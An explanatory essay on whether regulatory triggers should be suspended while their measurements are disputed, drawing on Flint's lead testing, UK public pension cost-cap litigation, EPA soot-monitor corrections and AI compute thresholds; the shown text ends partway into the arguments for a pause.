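# Suspending Regulatory Triggers While Their Measurements Are Disputed

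## What a regulatory trigger is and what suspending one means

A regulatory trigger is a rule that automatically imposes a set consequence when a measured quantity crosses a stated value. Governments use triggers in banking supervision, unemployment insurance and drinking-water safety, and since 2023 some have used them for artificial intelligence. Because the consequence depends on the measurement, anyone who disputes the measurement also disputes the consequence. Someone then has to decide whether to let the trigger take effect or suspend it during the dispute.

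The American rule on lead in drinking water is an example of a regulatory trigger. Lead mostly enters the water from old pipes on its way to the tap, so water systems treat the water to make it less corrosive. In *What do you mean when you say the action level has been exceeded...?*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains how it checks whether this treatment works. Water systems sample the taps of certain homes, including homes with lead service lines (the pipes that join a house to the water main). If more than 10 percent of the samples contain more than 15 parts per billion (ppb) of lead, the system must take steps such as educating the public and replacing lead service lines.

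The rule comes apart into five pieces, and other triggers do too:

1. The quantity that the rule's makers care about. Here it is how well corrosion control works across the whole system.
2. The proxy, which officials measure because they cannot measure that quantity directly. Here it is lead at the tap, boiled down to one figure called the 90th percentile: the level that 90 percent of the results do not exceed.
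3. The method of measurement: which homes to sample, how to draw the water, which results count.
4. The threshold, 15 ppb.
5. The consequence, meaning the duties that follow.

The threshold applies to the proxy measurement. The EPA notes that 15 ppb of lead is not a safe level for a home, and a city can comply even when one tap in ten is well above that level.

The method can decide the outcome, as it did in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 Flint switched its supply to river water without corrosion control. The next summer the city sent the state 71 samples, which together put it over the 15 ppb threshold for lead. State officials told the city to drop two of them, with readings of 104 and 20 ppb, and the city's figure fell below the threshold. According to Michigan Public's *Expert says Michigan officials changed a Flint lead report to avoid federal action* (2015), the state's reasons were that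 one home had a water filter and the other site was a business. The rules leave out filtered homes because a filter might make the reading too low, yet this home had the highest reading. The threshold and the consequence stayed the same, but the city escaped its duties to warn residents and to draw up a corrosion control plan.

### Why lawmakers use triggers

In *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, the natural resources policy scholars Nie and Schultz (2011) define a trigger as a commitment that an agency negotiates in advance to take a specified action if monitoring shows a specified result. They write that agencies nearly always seek discretion, while the people who live with their decisions want some assurance about what will happen. An agency that agrees to a trigger gives up some of its discretion to provide that assurance.

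American banking shows what can happen without a regulatory trigger. More than 2,900 banks and thrifts (savings institutions) failed in the 1980s and early 1990s. In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases, and it urged a "tripwire" system. Congress created one by law that year. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) explains that regulators must sort banks into five categories by their capital, the cushion that absorbs losses, and take harsher steps as a bank drops to a lower category.

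Such a rule is fast because the official does not have to build a case from scratch, and predictable because a bank can work out its own position from its balance sheet. Banks also have less reason to lobby for leniency, since the official has less of it to grant. But when people cannot bargain over the consequence, they bargain over the measurement instead, as Flint illustrates.

Lawmakers who adopt a trigger give up judgment, and sometimes time. Capital is a lagging indicator that falls after a bank's troubles have begun. GAO examined 18 banks and thrifts that had come under the capital rule. All were on a regulator's watch list by the time their capital category dropped, and most were under an enforcement action before they became undercapitalized. The sample was small and came from good economic years, but in these cases supervisors had identified problems before the trigger took effect.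 A sharp line also fits most risks badly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides people into two groups, and that thresholds favor whatever can be measured over the risk itself.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is when a trigger fires even though the true value is below the threshold, and a miss is when it doesn't fire even though the true value is above it.

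Flint's lead levels should have set off the trigger, but the city reported compliance in 2014 and 2015. In August 2015, residents working with Virginia Tech collected water from 268 homes. *Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis* (Pieper, Martin and colleagues, 2018) puts the 90th percentile for those homes at 26.8 ppb. That figure was more likely too low than too high. The homes belonged to volunteers, who may have been keener to test because they suspected their water, but records showed lead service lines at only 12 percent of the homes, and the federal rule calls for at least half. When the team rebuilt a sample with half lead lines, the estimate rose to 31.7 ppb.

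Banking records contain probable false alarms. GAO looked at 24 institutions that had fallen below a capital threshold, and in six cases regulators had decided that no action was warranted. One reason they gave was that an institution had misreported its capital. A change in sampling can also cause a false alarm. Flint's lead figure rose from 3 to 6 ppb in the second half of 2025, and State of Michigan's *Flint water enters 10th year of lead testing compliance* (2026) attributes part of the rise to the sample including more business sites, some of which use little water and have old plumbing. If the threshold had been 5 ppb, Flint would have exceeded it partly because of the change in sampling.

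Both errors, as defined here, involve a wrong figure. A trigger can also give the wrong result when the figure is correct, because the figure is a poor proxy. One example is the US Extended Benefits program, which, unlike the lead rule, pays people. Workers who have used up their regular unemployment benefits get up to 13 more weeks when unemployment in their state is high. According to the Hawaii Department of Labor, the state's "insured unemployment rate" must reach both 5 percent over 13 weeks and 120 percent of its average for the same weeks of the previous two years.

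That rate counts people who are eligible for regular benefits, so it leaves out workers who have exhausted them and need the extension. The trigger also compares the rate with earlier years, and in a long slump the rates from those years are already high. The Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* compared this trigger with versions based on the total unemployment rate and found that those versions would cover substantially more of the workers who had exhausted their regular benefits. In 2021 the Russell Sage Foundation's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* reported that the program had already switched off in many states while large numbers of workers still relied on it.

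Who gains from a pause depends on whether the trigger imposes a burden or confers a benefit. Pausing the lead rule saves the water system money but leaves residents without a warning. Pausing Extended Benefits during a slump hurts workers and saves money for the federal and state governments, which have traditionally split the cost evenly, according to ETA (2021), the Labor Department's employment and training agency. A government that pauses a benefit may therefore be ruling on a dispute in which it has money at stake.

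### What counts as a suspension

Suspending, or pausing, a trigger means temporarily stopping its consequence while the rule stays in law or policy. The British government did this with the cost cap on its public service pensions. During a suspension, the threshold stays the same and officials can keep measuring. When the suspension ends, crossing the threshold has its consequence again without a new rule.

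Other moves can look the same from outside, since under each of them somebody is spared a consequence.

- Repeal removes the rule. In February 2026 the Trump administration repealed tight limits on mercury from coal plants, as WTOP News' *Trump administration to stand by tough Biden-era mandates to replace lead pipes* (2026) reported, and a later government that wants them back will have to make them again.
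- Changing the threshold leaves a working trigger at a different value. In 2024 the EPA adopted a rule that lowers the lead action level from 15 to 10 ppb.
- An exemption releases one party and holds everyone else to the rule. Bank regulators have, for instance, taken no action against an institution that missed a capital ratio by a fraction of a percent.
- Postponement applies to a rule that has not yet begun. The federal lead level was still 15 ppb in early 2026, so if the EPA were to put back the start of the 10 ppb level, no water system would shed a duty that it already has.
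- Quiet non-enforcement leaves the rule on the books while officials fail to act on it, much as bank supervisors held back in the 1980s.

Non-enforcement is the one most easily confused with suspension, and the two differ mainly in what outsiders can see. A suspension is a decision with an author and a date, so people who object to it have something to challenge. Officials who do nothing leave no such record. The dropped samples in Flint were even harder to spot, because on paper officials had applied the trigger exactly as written and the threshold had not been crossed.

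### Training compute and capability tests

Rules for AI rely mainly on two proxies. The older in law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Developers train a model by running data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over and over again, and all of this takes arithmetic. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip at full speed gets through

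$$3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 604{,}800 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}.$$

At that rate a developer would need about 53,000 such chips for a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU AI Act. Real training runs need more, because chips do not run at full speed the whole time.

Regulators chose training compute largely for its convenience. A developer can estimate it before training starts, so duties such as protecting the model from theft can apply in time. It is also easy to calculate, and the companies that rent out computing power could in principle check it. But Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk. They explain that more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable, which tends to make it riskier, but each of these links is loose. One reason compute is a crude proxy has since become more important. Brundage,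 Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that early rules focused on pre-training, the large initial training run, whereas models now owe more of their ability to later reinforcement learning and to the computing power they use while answering.

The five pieces fit the AI Act fairly well. Its makers care about systemic risk, the proxy is training compute, and the consequence is a set of duties that includes notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The method of measurement is in practice the developer's own count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has an independent technical way to verify the compute figures developers report.

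A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers give it tasks, such as finding security flaws in software, then score the results and compare them with a level set beforehand. Other tests measure how much the model speeds up a kind of work, such as AI research. A model that scores low may do better with more training or better tools, so thorough testers try to bring out its full ability before they score it. AI companies have built their own safety policies around such tests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, all of which call for stronger security and tighter controls on release when a model reaches certain capability thresholds.

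According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), capability is more closely related to risk, but compute is easier to measure. Nobody can run the final capability tests until the model exists, either. Heim and Koessler therefore propose a compute threshold to identify models that deserve a closer look, and capability thresholds to decide which safeguards those models need. Bommasani and colleagues agree that compute works best as a first filter, if regulators use it at all, but they leave open which capability tests are trustworthy enough to base legal requirements on. Crossing either kind of threshold imposes burdens on the developer, who therefore stands to gain if the threshold is suspended. When the threshold is based on training compute, the developer also supplies the measurement.

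## How Britain paused and restarted its public pension cost cap

In January 2019 the British government suspended a trigger that was about to improve the pensions of public servants such as firefighters, nurses and teachers. A court ruling had cast doubt on what those pensions would cost. When the government finished the calculation almost three years later, it included the cost of complying with the ruling, which eliminated the improvements.

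### How the mechanism works

In 2011 a commission under Lord Hutton recommended a ceiling on what taxpayers pay toward public service pensions, with automatic adjustments if costs rose above it. Ministers accepted this and added a matching floor, so that members would gain if costs fell below it. Parliament provided for both in the Public Service Pensions Act 2013. The mechanism started in April 2015 along with new pension schemes, which base pensions on average career pay instead of final salary.

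Mr Justice Choudhury describes the steps in the High Court's *Fire Brigades Union (R on the application of) v His Majesty's Treasury* (2023):

1. Each scheme has a target cost, known as the employer cost cap, which is a percentage of members' pensionable pay.
2. Every four years actuaries value the scheme and work out its current cost on the same scale.
3. The cost may drift up to 2 percentage points either side of the target. This band is the corridor, and its edges are the floor and the ceiling.
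4. If the cost falls below the floor, members must get better benefits or pay lower contributions. If it rises above the ceiling, they must accept worse benefits or pay more. Either way the change has to bring the cost all the way back to the target.
5. The minister consults a board for the scheme on how to do this. If they cannot agree, the minister must change the accrual rate, which is the fraction of a year's pay that a member earns as annual pension for each year of work.

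The measured cost leaves a good deal out. Clarke (2021), in *Cost control mechanism*, a review that he wrote as Government Actuary, gives it as

$$\text{cost} = A + B - C - D.$$

Here A is the cost of the pensions members will earn over the next few years, B is the shortfall (or surplus) on pensions they have already earned, and C is what members pay in. D removes the effect of changes in the discount rate, which actuaries use to convert future pensions into today's money, because only "member costs", such as those from longer lives or higher pay, are supposed to count. Employers, and so mostly taxpayers, carry the financial risks.

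The English firefighters' scheme shows how the numbers work. Its target was 16.8 percent of pay, so the floor was 14.8 percent and the ceiling 18.8 percent. The 2016 valuation put the cost at 11.6 percent. That was below the floor, and members were due an improvement worth the whole gap to the target:

$$16.8 - 11.6 = 5.2 \text{ percent of pay.}$$

By default, the accrual rate would have risen from 1/59.7 to 1/51.2. For a firefighter on £30,000, a year's work would have added about £586 to the annual pension instead of £503. At either edge of the corridor, a small difference in measured cost can also cause a large change in benefits. Firefighters would have got no improvement at a measured cost of 14.9 percent, but one worth 2.1 percent of pay at 14.7 percent.

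The Act lets the Treasury decide how pension costs are measured, by issuing Directions that set the data, method and assumptions and can specify which costs count. The Treasury must consult the Government Actuary first, but the department responsible for controlling public spending still sets the method for a test that can require it to spend more.

### The early results and the McCloud ruling

By October 2017, officials could see that the first test would show costs below the floor across the public sector. Pay had risen less than expected, life expectancy had improved more slowly, and more members had swapped part of their pension for a lump sum.

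In December 2017, a year before the ruling that led to the pause, Treasury officials proposed consulting on changes to the mechanism. In February 2018, a month after an appeal tribunal had largely sided with workers suing over the 2015 reforms, they recommended suspending the valuations until the lawsuit was resolved. The Chancellor decided against a suspension. He told the Prime Minister that a delay could arguably be justified but risked a legal challenge and trouble with unions and Parliament, and that he was "reluctantly of the view" that the mechanism should run. In September 2018 ministers announced the valuations' provisional results, with improvements to pension benefits to follow in April 2019.

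The lawsuit arose because the government had let members close to retirement stay in the old pension schemes when the new ones began. Younger judges and firefighters argued that this was age discrimination, and on 20 December 2018 the Court of Appeal agreed, in the case known as McCloud. The government had to compensate the younger members, but nobody yet knew what form the compensation would take or how much it would cost.

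### The pause of January 2019

On 30 January 2019 Liz Truss, the Treasury minister responsible for public spending, announced that the government was pausing the mechanism. She said the ruling could cost around £4 billion a year and that it was no longer possible to value the pensions "with any certainty" (Hansard, 2019). Two weeks later a Treasury director wrote to the Government Actuary that ministers wanted the pause to last until the uncertainty was gone (Smewing, 2019, in *Public Service Pensions (Valuations and Employer Cost Cap) (Amendment) Directions 2019*). The Treasury relied on its ordinary power to issue Directions, so the pause needed no new law. The Government Actuary agreed that the pause was reasonable.

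The Treasury later defended the pause more fully in its *Update on the Cost Control Element of the 2016 Valuations* (2020). It argued that without a pause, schemes would probably have changed benefits based on wrong assumptions about what members were entitled to. This argument is serious because the ruling had changed what many members could claim for the years after 2015.

But the Treasury did have a figure, because it paused only the part of the valuation that affected members and let the part that set employers' contributions go ahead. For that part, actuaries calculated the same number the trigger would have used, under another name. The firefighters' 11.6 percent comes from that calculation. The Treasury did not have the cost of the remedy for the discrimination. It needed that cost to apply the trigger only if the remedy was the kind of cost the trigger should count, and in January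 2019 the government had not publicly decided whether it was.

From April 2019, employers paid new contribution rates, which included an allowance for better benefits that members did not receive.

### What the unions objected to

The unions complained that members had already earned the improvements under rules the government had agreed to. Greenwood (2019), in *Public sector pension row as Govt pulls plug on revaluation*, quotes Paul Nowak of the Trades Union Congress, who said that the schemes had cost less than expected and that members should therefore get lower contributions or better pensions. The government responded that it would make the improvements as planned if it won its appeal. If it lost, it would compensate employees in a way that satisfied the judgment, but it did not say what would then happen to the improvements.

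Garry Graham of Prospect, another union, told Civil Service World, in *Fury as Treasury pauses Civil Service Pension Scheme valuation*, that the delay implied the government wanted to pass its legal liability on to public sector workers. The High Court's account supports his suspicion. In a paper of 11 January 2019 recommending the pause, the Treasury reminded ministers of their earlier steer that employees, not taxpayers, should bear the cost of the ruling.

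The FDA, which represents senior civil servants, asked whether the Treasury would have delayed "if the cost cap meant an increase in subscriptions" (FDA, 2019). There is no way to know. Ministers did not always side with the taxpayer: in December 2020, a year before the calculation was finished, they agreed to waive any cuts it might require. But the officials who recommended a suspension in early 2018 knew that the expected result was expensive for the government.

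### How the restart settled the result

The Supreme Court refused to hear the government's appeal in June 2019, which left the question of who should pay for the remedy, which Treasury officials had been working on since March. A paper for their pensions board noted that passing the cost to members through the mechanism would also remove the floor breaches, without any need to modify the mechanism. In September the officials listed four options: make the improvements and pay for the remedy as well, count the remedy in the mechanism, reset the targets, or cut the rate at which members earn pensions. They preferred to reset the targets, with counting the remedy as the fallback. By April 2020 they were recommending counting the remedy instead, and the minister agreed in principle.

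On 16 July 2020 the government announced that it would lift the pause and count the remedy as a member cost. It reasoned that the mechanism covers costs that affect the value of the pensions to members, and that the remedy makes those pensions more valuable.

There was a respectable case against treating the bill for unlawful discrimination as a member cost. Under the 2014 rules, the cost of future pensions had been calculated as though nobody had transitional protection, so that a temporary arrangement would not distort the result. The bill also did not much resemble the standard examples of member costs, which were life expectancy, pay and career paths. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, argued that the government had caused the cost and should bear it. In its 2014 guidance, however, the Treasury had warned that unexpected costs might arise and that ministers would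 decide case by case whether these should affect members.

Eighteen months of waiting had made the size of the remedy clearer, but could not settle whose cost it was, because that was a choice about what the trigger should measure. For the firefighters, counting the remedy turned a cost 5.2 percent of pay below the target into a breach of the ceiling by 14.6 percent, although the target and the corridor had not changed. If the court measured both figures from the target, the remedy had added 19.8 percent of pay.

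Part of that huge swing came from another choice about method. Actuaries generally spread the cost of past service over 15 years, but the Treasury charged the remedy over four. An internal paper admitted that the mismatch might undermine the claim that the mechanism should have captured the remedy anyway. The government's reason, according to the Civil Service Pension Scheme's *Scheme valuations and the cost control mechanism*, was that a short period lines up the people who pay with the people who benefit, and the Government Actuary had advised that it was reasonable. As a rough check, ignoring interest and pay growth, spreading the same sum over 15 years would have added

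$$19.8 \times \tfrac{4}{15} \approx 5.3 \text{ percent of pay}$$

and brought the firefighters' cost to 16.9 percent, almost exactly on target. So they would have lost their improvement either way. The four-year period accounts for the breach of the ceiling.

In December 2020 ministers decided to waive any ceiling breaches and honour any floor breaches. The waiver protected members from cuts, but the promise to honour floor breaches had no effect, because none remained under the new Directions, which the Treasury issued on 7 October 2021 and which included the remedy. Schemes completed the calculation in December 2021.

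### Who paid

The pause gave the government time to design the remedy before changing anyone's benefits, and it avoided an increase the government might later have wanted to take back. Members lost the improvement due from April 2019 but bore only part of the remedy's cost. On the firefighters' figures, they gave up an improvement worth 5.2 percent of pay, and the waiver left the government with the remaining cost, 14.6 percent of pay.

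The remedy covers only people who were already in service by 31 March 2012, so anyone who joined later lost the improvement and got nothing in exchange. In its equality assessment, the Treasury acknowledged that these later joiners were likely to be younger and more likely to be women. But it called the approach fair and proportionate, partly because any scheme that shares costs will sometimes make one group pay for another.

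### The court challenges

The Fire Brigades Union (FBU) challenged the pause itself in court on 20 April 2020. Three months later the government announced the restart, and the parties agreed to put the case on hold until the new Directions came out. The case stayed on hold, so the judges never ruled on whether the pause was lawful.

The FBU and the BMA then challenged the 2021 Directions on a total of eight grounds. They argued that the law did not allow the Treasury to count the cost of the remedy, that the Treasury had broken promises and failed to consult, and that the result discriminated against younger members. The High Court rejected all eight grounds in March 2023. Choudhury found that the Act used "costs" broadly and made no exception for the cost of the remedy, and that the government had made no promise clear enough to bind it.

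The FBU complained that the Directions had retroactively wiped out its earlier case. Choudhury disagreed. According to the LGPS Scheme Advisory Board's *LGPS SAB Advice Note* (2026), he reasoned that the valuation was unfinished when the pause began and that members had no accrued right to an improvement. The government had stopped the process about two months before the improvements were due to start, so what looked like a mere delay kept members from gaining a right to them.

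The unions lost again in April 2024, in the Court of Appeal's *BMA v HMT and FBU v HMT* (2024). Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing accepted that the remedy was compensation for a civil wrong. But she reasoned that it was also a member cost, or something close to one, because it gave members pensions they had been entitled to all along. She concluded that the Act therefore required the Treasury to count the remedy, which was more than the Treasury needed to win. She found the discrimination claim difficult, but agreed with Choudhury that counting the remedy took the same improvement from every member and that the unequal effect came from the 2012 cut-off. The Supreme Court's *Permission to Appeal* (2024) records that the FBU was refused permission on 22 July because its appeal raised no arguable point of law.

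Under the rulings, the Treasury was entitled to choose this input, but that does not make it a good way to run a trigger. By then, the Government Actuary had found many problems with the mechanism apart from McCloud.

### The review and the redesign

Ministers asked for a review in 2018, when the provisional results came in, and Clarke's report appeared in June 2021. He found that measured costs had fallen by an average of 3.8 percent of pay across six of the largest schemes. Lower life expectancy accounted for about half of the fall. Most of the fall reflected new assumptions about the future rather than past events.

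Clarke called the outcome "somewhat perverse". Employers' contributions were rising by as much as 9 percent of pay, mainly because of a lower discount rate, which the mechanism excludes. Improving benefits at the same time would have added to that cost. About 60 percent of the measured saving came from the old schemes, where older members had most of their service, but the mechanism could improve benefits only in the new schemes, which would have helped younger members most. Although the government had said that only "extraordinary, unpredictable events" should trigger the mechanism, he concluded that ordinary changes in the assumptions would often trigger it.

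In October 2021 the government adopted three of his proposals, to apply from the 2020 valuations:

- The corridor widened from 2 to 3 percentage points either side of the target. The government expected this to produce a breach about once in ten valuations, or every 40 years. The price is a higher cliff, since costs can move further before anything happens.
- The mechanism now counts only the new schemes, the ones whose benefits it can change.
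- An economic check blocks a change in benefits unless the breach would still have occurred with long-term economic assumptions included. The check depends on an independent forecast of economic growth, which is meant to keep ministers from influencing it.

Clarke had also suggested a review stage, in which a panel or the government would decide whether to apply a result, but the reforms did not include it.

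Under the redesign, the government's policy statement *Public Service Pensions* excludes the remedy from the mechanism starting with the 2020 valuations, because the remedy relates to the old schemes. The government says the 2016 valuations had already captured the cost in full. Oddly, the remedy therefore counted only in the 2016 valuations, the round in which members had been due an improvement.

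## Identifying what is in dispute

People who want a trigger paused usually say that the number behind it is uncertain. That can mean several things, and waiting helps with only some of them, so the first step is to work out what the parties disagree about. Disputes about a measurement come in five kinds:

- Random error: the method is sound, but repeated readings scatter around the true value.
- Known bias: the readings are off in one direction, by an amount that someone can estimate and remove.
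- What to count: the parties disagree about which items belong in the figure, or which yardstick is the right one.
- A missing fact: the answer depends on something that a court or a study has yet to supply.
- A doubtful proxy: the figure may not track what the rule's makers care about, however carefully officials measure it.

A sixth dispute is over where the threshold should lie. This is a question of values, though people often present it as one of measurement. A long fight over American air monitors involves all six kinds of dispute.

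### The Teledyne monitors

In February 2024 the EPA lowered its annual limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. These particles are soot and other specks small enough to cause heart and lung disease. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments v. Zeldin* (2026), the EPA must designate every area as meeting a new limit, failing it or unclassifiable within two years of setting it. A state with a failing area must draw up a cleanup plan, and large new polluters there must offset their emissions.

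The reference method draws air through a filter for 24 hours and weighs the filter before and after. Teledyne's T640 monitor measures how the particles scatter light, which gives continuous readings with less upkeep. The EPA approved it as equivalent in 2016, and by 2023 states were reporting data from about 400 of them. According to EPA (2024), the monitors read about 20 percent higher than filter samplers at the same sites, and higher still in smoke. At that rate, air with 8 micrograms of particles per cubic meter would be measured at 9.6 and fail the standard.

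Teledyne developed a correction, which the EPA approved in 2023. In May 2024 the agency applied it to all the readings back to 2017 and kept the originals in its database. A state could opt out for a site if it showed that the uncorrected data were better there. The new limit stayed in force throughout. When commenters asked the agency to delay the limit, EPA (2024) replied that a delay was beyond the scope of a data correction.

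The correction works hour by hour. In hours warmer than 20°C, it subtracts 0.925 from any reading above 5. In cooler hours, it subtracts 1.861 from any reading above 10. It multiplies lower readings by about 0.813. Suppose that a monitor shows a steady 10.5 all year and that half the hours are warm. The corrected average is

$$\frac{(10.5 - 0.925) + (10.5 - 1.861)}{2} \approx 9.1,$$

just over the limit. Georgia EPD (2026), the state's environmental agency, argues that multiplying every reading by 0.813 works better. That would give 8.5, and the area would pass.

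Georgia compared the two corrections using 68,096 pairs of readings from 217 sites nationwide. With the EPA's correction, the monitors still read 6.4 percent high on average and more than 10 percent high at 31 percent of the sites, according to the NR3 Coalition's *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026). With Georgia's, only a few sites still read more than 10 percent high. The coalition represents manufacturers who would pay for new controls, but these figures come from state regulators.

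Other critics thought the EPA had gone too far in lowering the readings. E&E News' *EPA update to soot monitoring data could ease compliance* called the retroactive change unprecedented at the federal level. Environmental and health groups doubted that it was legal and, as E&E News reported, had seen little evidence for it. They had a point about the evidence, because Teledyne kept the formula secret until after the comment period. Their worry about health is weaker, because the EPA pointed out that the studies behind the limit mostly used data from before the T640, so the correction brings the readings closer to the kind of data those studies used.

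### Random error and known bias

Even good instruments scatter. Hanley (2022), in a presentation for the EPA, puts the random error of filter samplers at 7.6 percent for a single day's reading. But regulators judge an area on three years of data, and random errors mostly cancel out in an average. With 365 daily readings and independent errors, the error in the average is about

$$\frac{7.6}{\sqrt{365}} \approx 0.4 \text{ percent},$$

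or 0.04 micrograms at the limit. More readings settle this kind of dispute, and anyone can work out beforehand how many it will take. A pause rarely helps, since some scatter always remains. Rule-makers can allow for it in advance with a guard band, a margin between the legal threshold and the value at which officials act.

Averaging does not remove bias, because if every reading is 20 percent high, the average is too. A comparison with a better instrument settles the matter, and that can be quick. The EPA took three months to get from its proposal to corrected data. State and local regulators complained in a letter from their association, AAPCA's *RFC 26002* (2026), that the work delayed the official 2023 figures, which came out about two months after those for other pollutants. Getting someone to act took longer. Agencies had been reporting the bias since soon after the monitors arrived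 in 2017.

A known bias is usually a reason to correct the figure and keep applying the trigger. If nobody trusts the correction, another instrument may provide a usable measurement. Georgia, for example, now relies on filter samplers at almost all its T640 sites.

### What to count

The T640 monitors look less biased when compared with the portable filter samplers the EPA uses for audits than when compared with the states' samplers. Georgia EPD argues that the states' samplers are the right standard for comparison even if they read low, because most of the health studies used them. If those samplers read 10 percent low, researchers who found harm at a true level of 10 would have recorded it as 9, and regulators would have set the limit at 9. A perfectly accurate monitor would then fail an area with a true level of 9.5, which is below the level where the studies found harm.

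I find no experiment that could refute this, since the argument is about what the limit of 9 means.

Disputes over smoke are also about what a measurement should include. Federal rules let states ask the EPA to exclude days when events such as wildfires raised the readings, and Georgia estimated that the EPA's correction would double these requests from 125 to 250. Flint's filtered home raised the same kind of dispute, as does the question of which operations to count in an AI model's training compute.

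When a dispute is over how to define a measure, whoever has the authority to define it can settle the dispute at any time. Waiting brings no new evidence, but it gives the decision-maker time to see which definition produces the result they prefer. A pause is therefore hard to justify unless the decision has a deadline.

### A missing fact

Pausing a trigger makes most sense when a fact is missing and someone is about to supply it. After the McCloud ruling, nobody knew what remedy British pension scheme members would get. In the air quality case, nobody knew whether the new limit was lawful. States and business groups had challenged it in court, and a ruling against it would have ended the EPA's duty to designate areas.

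A court or a study can take months or years, but it produces an answer. The decision-maker still has to check that the answer is relevant to the trigger. In the McCloud case, the trigger depended on what to count.

### A doubtful proxy

The limit is set in terms of particle mass, which the T640 estimates from scattered light. Light-scattering monitors assume that all particles have the same optical properties, and this assumption can fail badly in smoke. The NR3 Coalition cites laboratory tests in which EPA and US Forest Service researchers fed smoke to the T640 and found large errors in both directions. Moisture also affects the readings. Georgia ran two T640s in Macon with different humidity settings for seven months in 2025, and one read 14.6 percent above the filter sampler while the other read 15 percent below it.

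A single formula cannot remove an error that changes with the weather and the source of the particles. When the correction came out, Hanley (2023) warned that readings might still be too high at sites with heavy wood smoke. At such a site, the known bias has become a reason to doubt the proxy.

Research can show how well a proxy tracks its target, but this often takes years and may never satisfy everyone, so a pause on this ground could last indefinitely. It makes sense mainly when a replacement is coming and the trigger would do serious harm in the meantime. Here the replacement already exists, since a state can put a filter sampler at a smoky site.

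### Where the threshold should lie

The EPA's science advisers all agreed that the old limit of 12 was too high. Jones (2026) reports in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* that most favored a new limit between 8 and 10, and a minority favored one between 10 and 11. Better monitors would not have settled their disagreement, because they also had to judge how much protection is enough.

Under the Trump administration, the EPA asked a court to strike down its own soot limit, partly because the agency had not considered costs. An agency spokeswoman said that the rule could cost billions of dollars and that it did not rest on a full review of the science, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* (2026). Only the second of these objections is about evidence. The court rejected the agency's arguments in June 2026, more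 than two years after the challenge began.

One way to spot a dispute about values is to ask the objectors whether they would accept the threshold if the instruments were perfect. If they would not, better measurement cannot satisfy them, and suspending the trigger gives them a temporary win on a question that lawmakers, regulators and courts should decide.

### Four tests for a particular case

A measurement dispute affects whether a trigger applies only if settling it could move the case across the threshold. For example, suppose a town must close its beach when a water sample contains more than 500 bacteria. The laboratory reports 900, and the town objects that the laboratory's method reads 20 percent high. Even if the town is right, the true figure is 750, and the beach should still close. If the laboratory had reported 560, the true figure would be 467 if the town were right, so whether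 the beach should close would depend on the objection.

The average bias remaining in the T640 data makes a true level of 9 read as about 9.6. An area that reads 9.4 might therefore meet the standard, while one that reads 12 almost certainly fails it, unless its monitor is among the worst. The NR3 Coalition asked the EPA to suspend the use of T640 data in all decisions that impose costs, which would cover far more than the close cases. Shelby County, Tennessee, got a narrower two-year exclusion for the readings of one faulty monitor.

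The next test is whether a named event will settle the dispute. Suppose a bridge closes to trucks when a sensor detects too much strain, and the owner says the sensor is broken. The closure rule could be paused until an engineer inspects the sensor on May 14, but a pause until confidence in the sensor returns would have no definite end.

The EPA failed this test in court. It missed its February 2026 deadline for designating areas, and when health groups and states sued, it asked the judge to wait for the ruling on whether the soot limit was lawful. The agency lost that ruling the day after the hearing, then said it might appeal further. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to wait for an appeal that might end the case "months or years from now" when delay could harm people's health. It set a new deadline of February 6, 2027, according to Inside Climate News'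 *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules*. *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that the agency has appealed that order too, but in October it told the states how it would make the designations.

It also matters who holds the data. Suppose a city fines a nightclub for noise, and the club replies that the city's meter was picking up traffic. The club has its own meter but will not share the log. Sharing it could settle the dispute quickly, so pausing the fine would reward the club for withholding it. If the city withheld its log instead, the club would have a much stronger case for a pause, because it could not check the city's figure.

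Once the T640 formula was public, Georgia could redo the EPA's calculations, and it found mistakes that shifted some readings by as much as 1 microgram, a ninth of the limit.

Finally, it matters whether the dispute arose before or after the result was known. Suppose a fishery closes when a survey finds less than 10,000 tons of fish. Boat owners who criticize the survey's nets in March, before the count, deserve more trust than owners who first do so in July, after a count of 9,400 tons. The nets may be faulty in either case, but people look hardest for errors in results they dislike, so a late complaint tends to leave out the errors that ran in their favor. Some people also create doubt on purpose to win a delay.

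State agencies complained about the T640 monitor years before the EPA lowered the limit, which makes the bias easy to believe. The manufacturers asked for a suspension in January 2026, a month before the designations were due.

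## The arguments for suspending and for letting the trigger run

The British pension unions wanted the government to act on a disputed figure, while the American manufacturers wanted the EPA to stop using one. Each side wanted what suited it, but both positions have respectable arguments behind them. Most of those arguments depend partly on facts that can be checked, such as whether an instrument's errors are the same everywhere, and in practice those facts often determine which argument prevails.

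### The case for a pause

The most basic complaint is that acting on a bad number is arbitrary:

1. A government may impose a trigger's consequence only so far as the number behind it tracks what the law cares about.
2. Nobody has good grounds to think that this number does.
3. So the government should not impose the consequence until somebody has such grounds.

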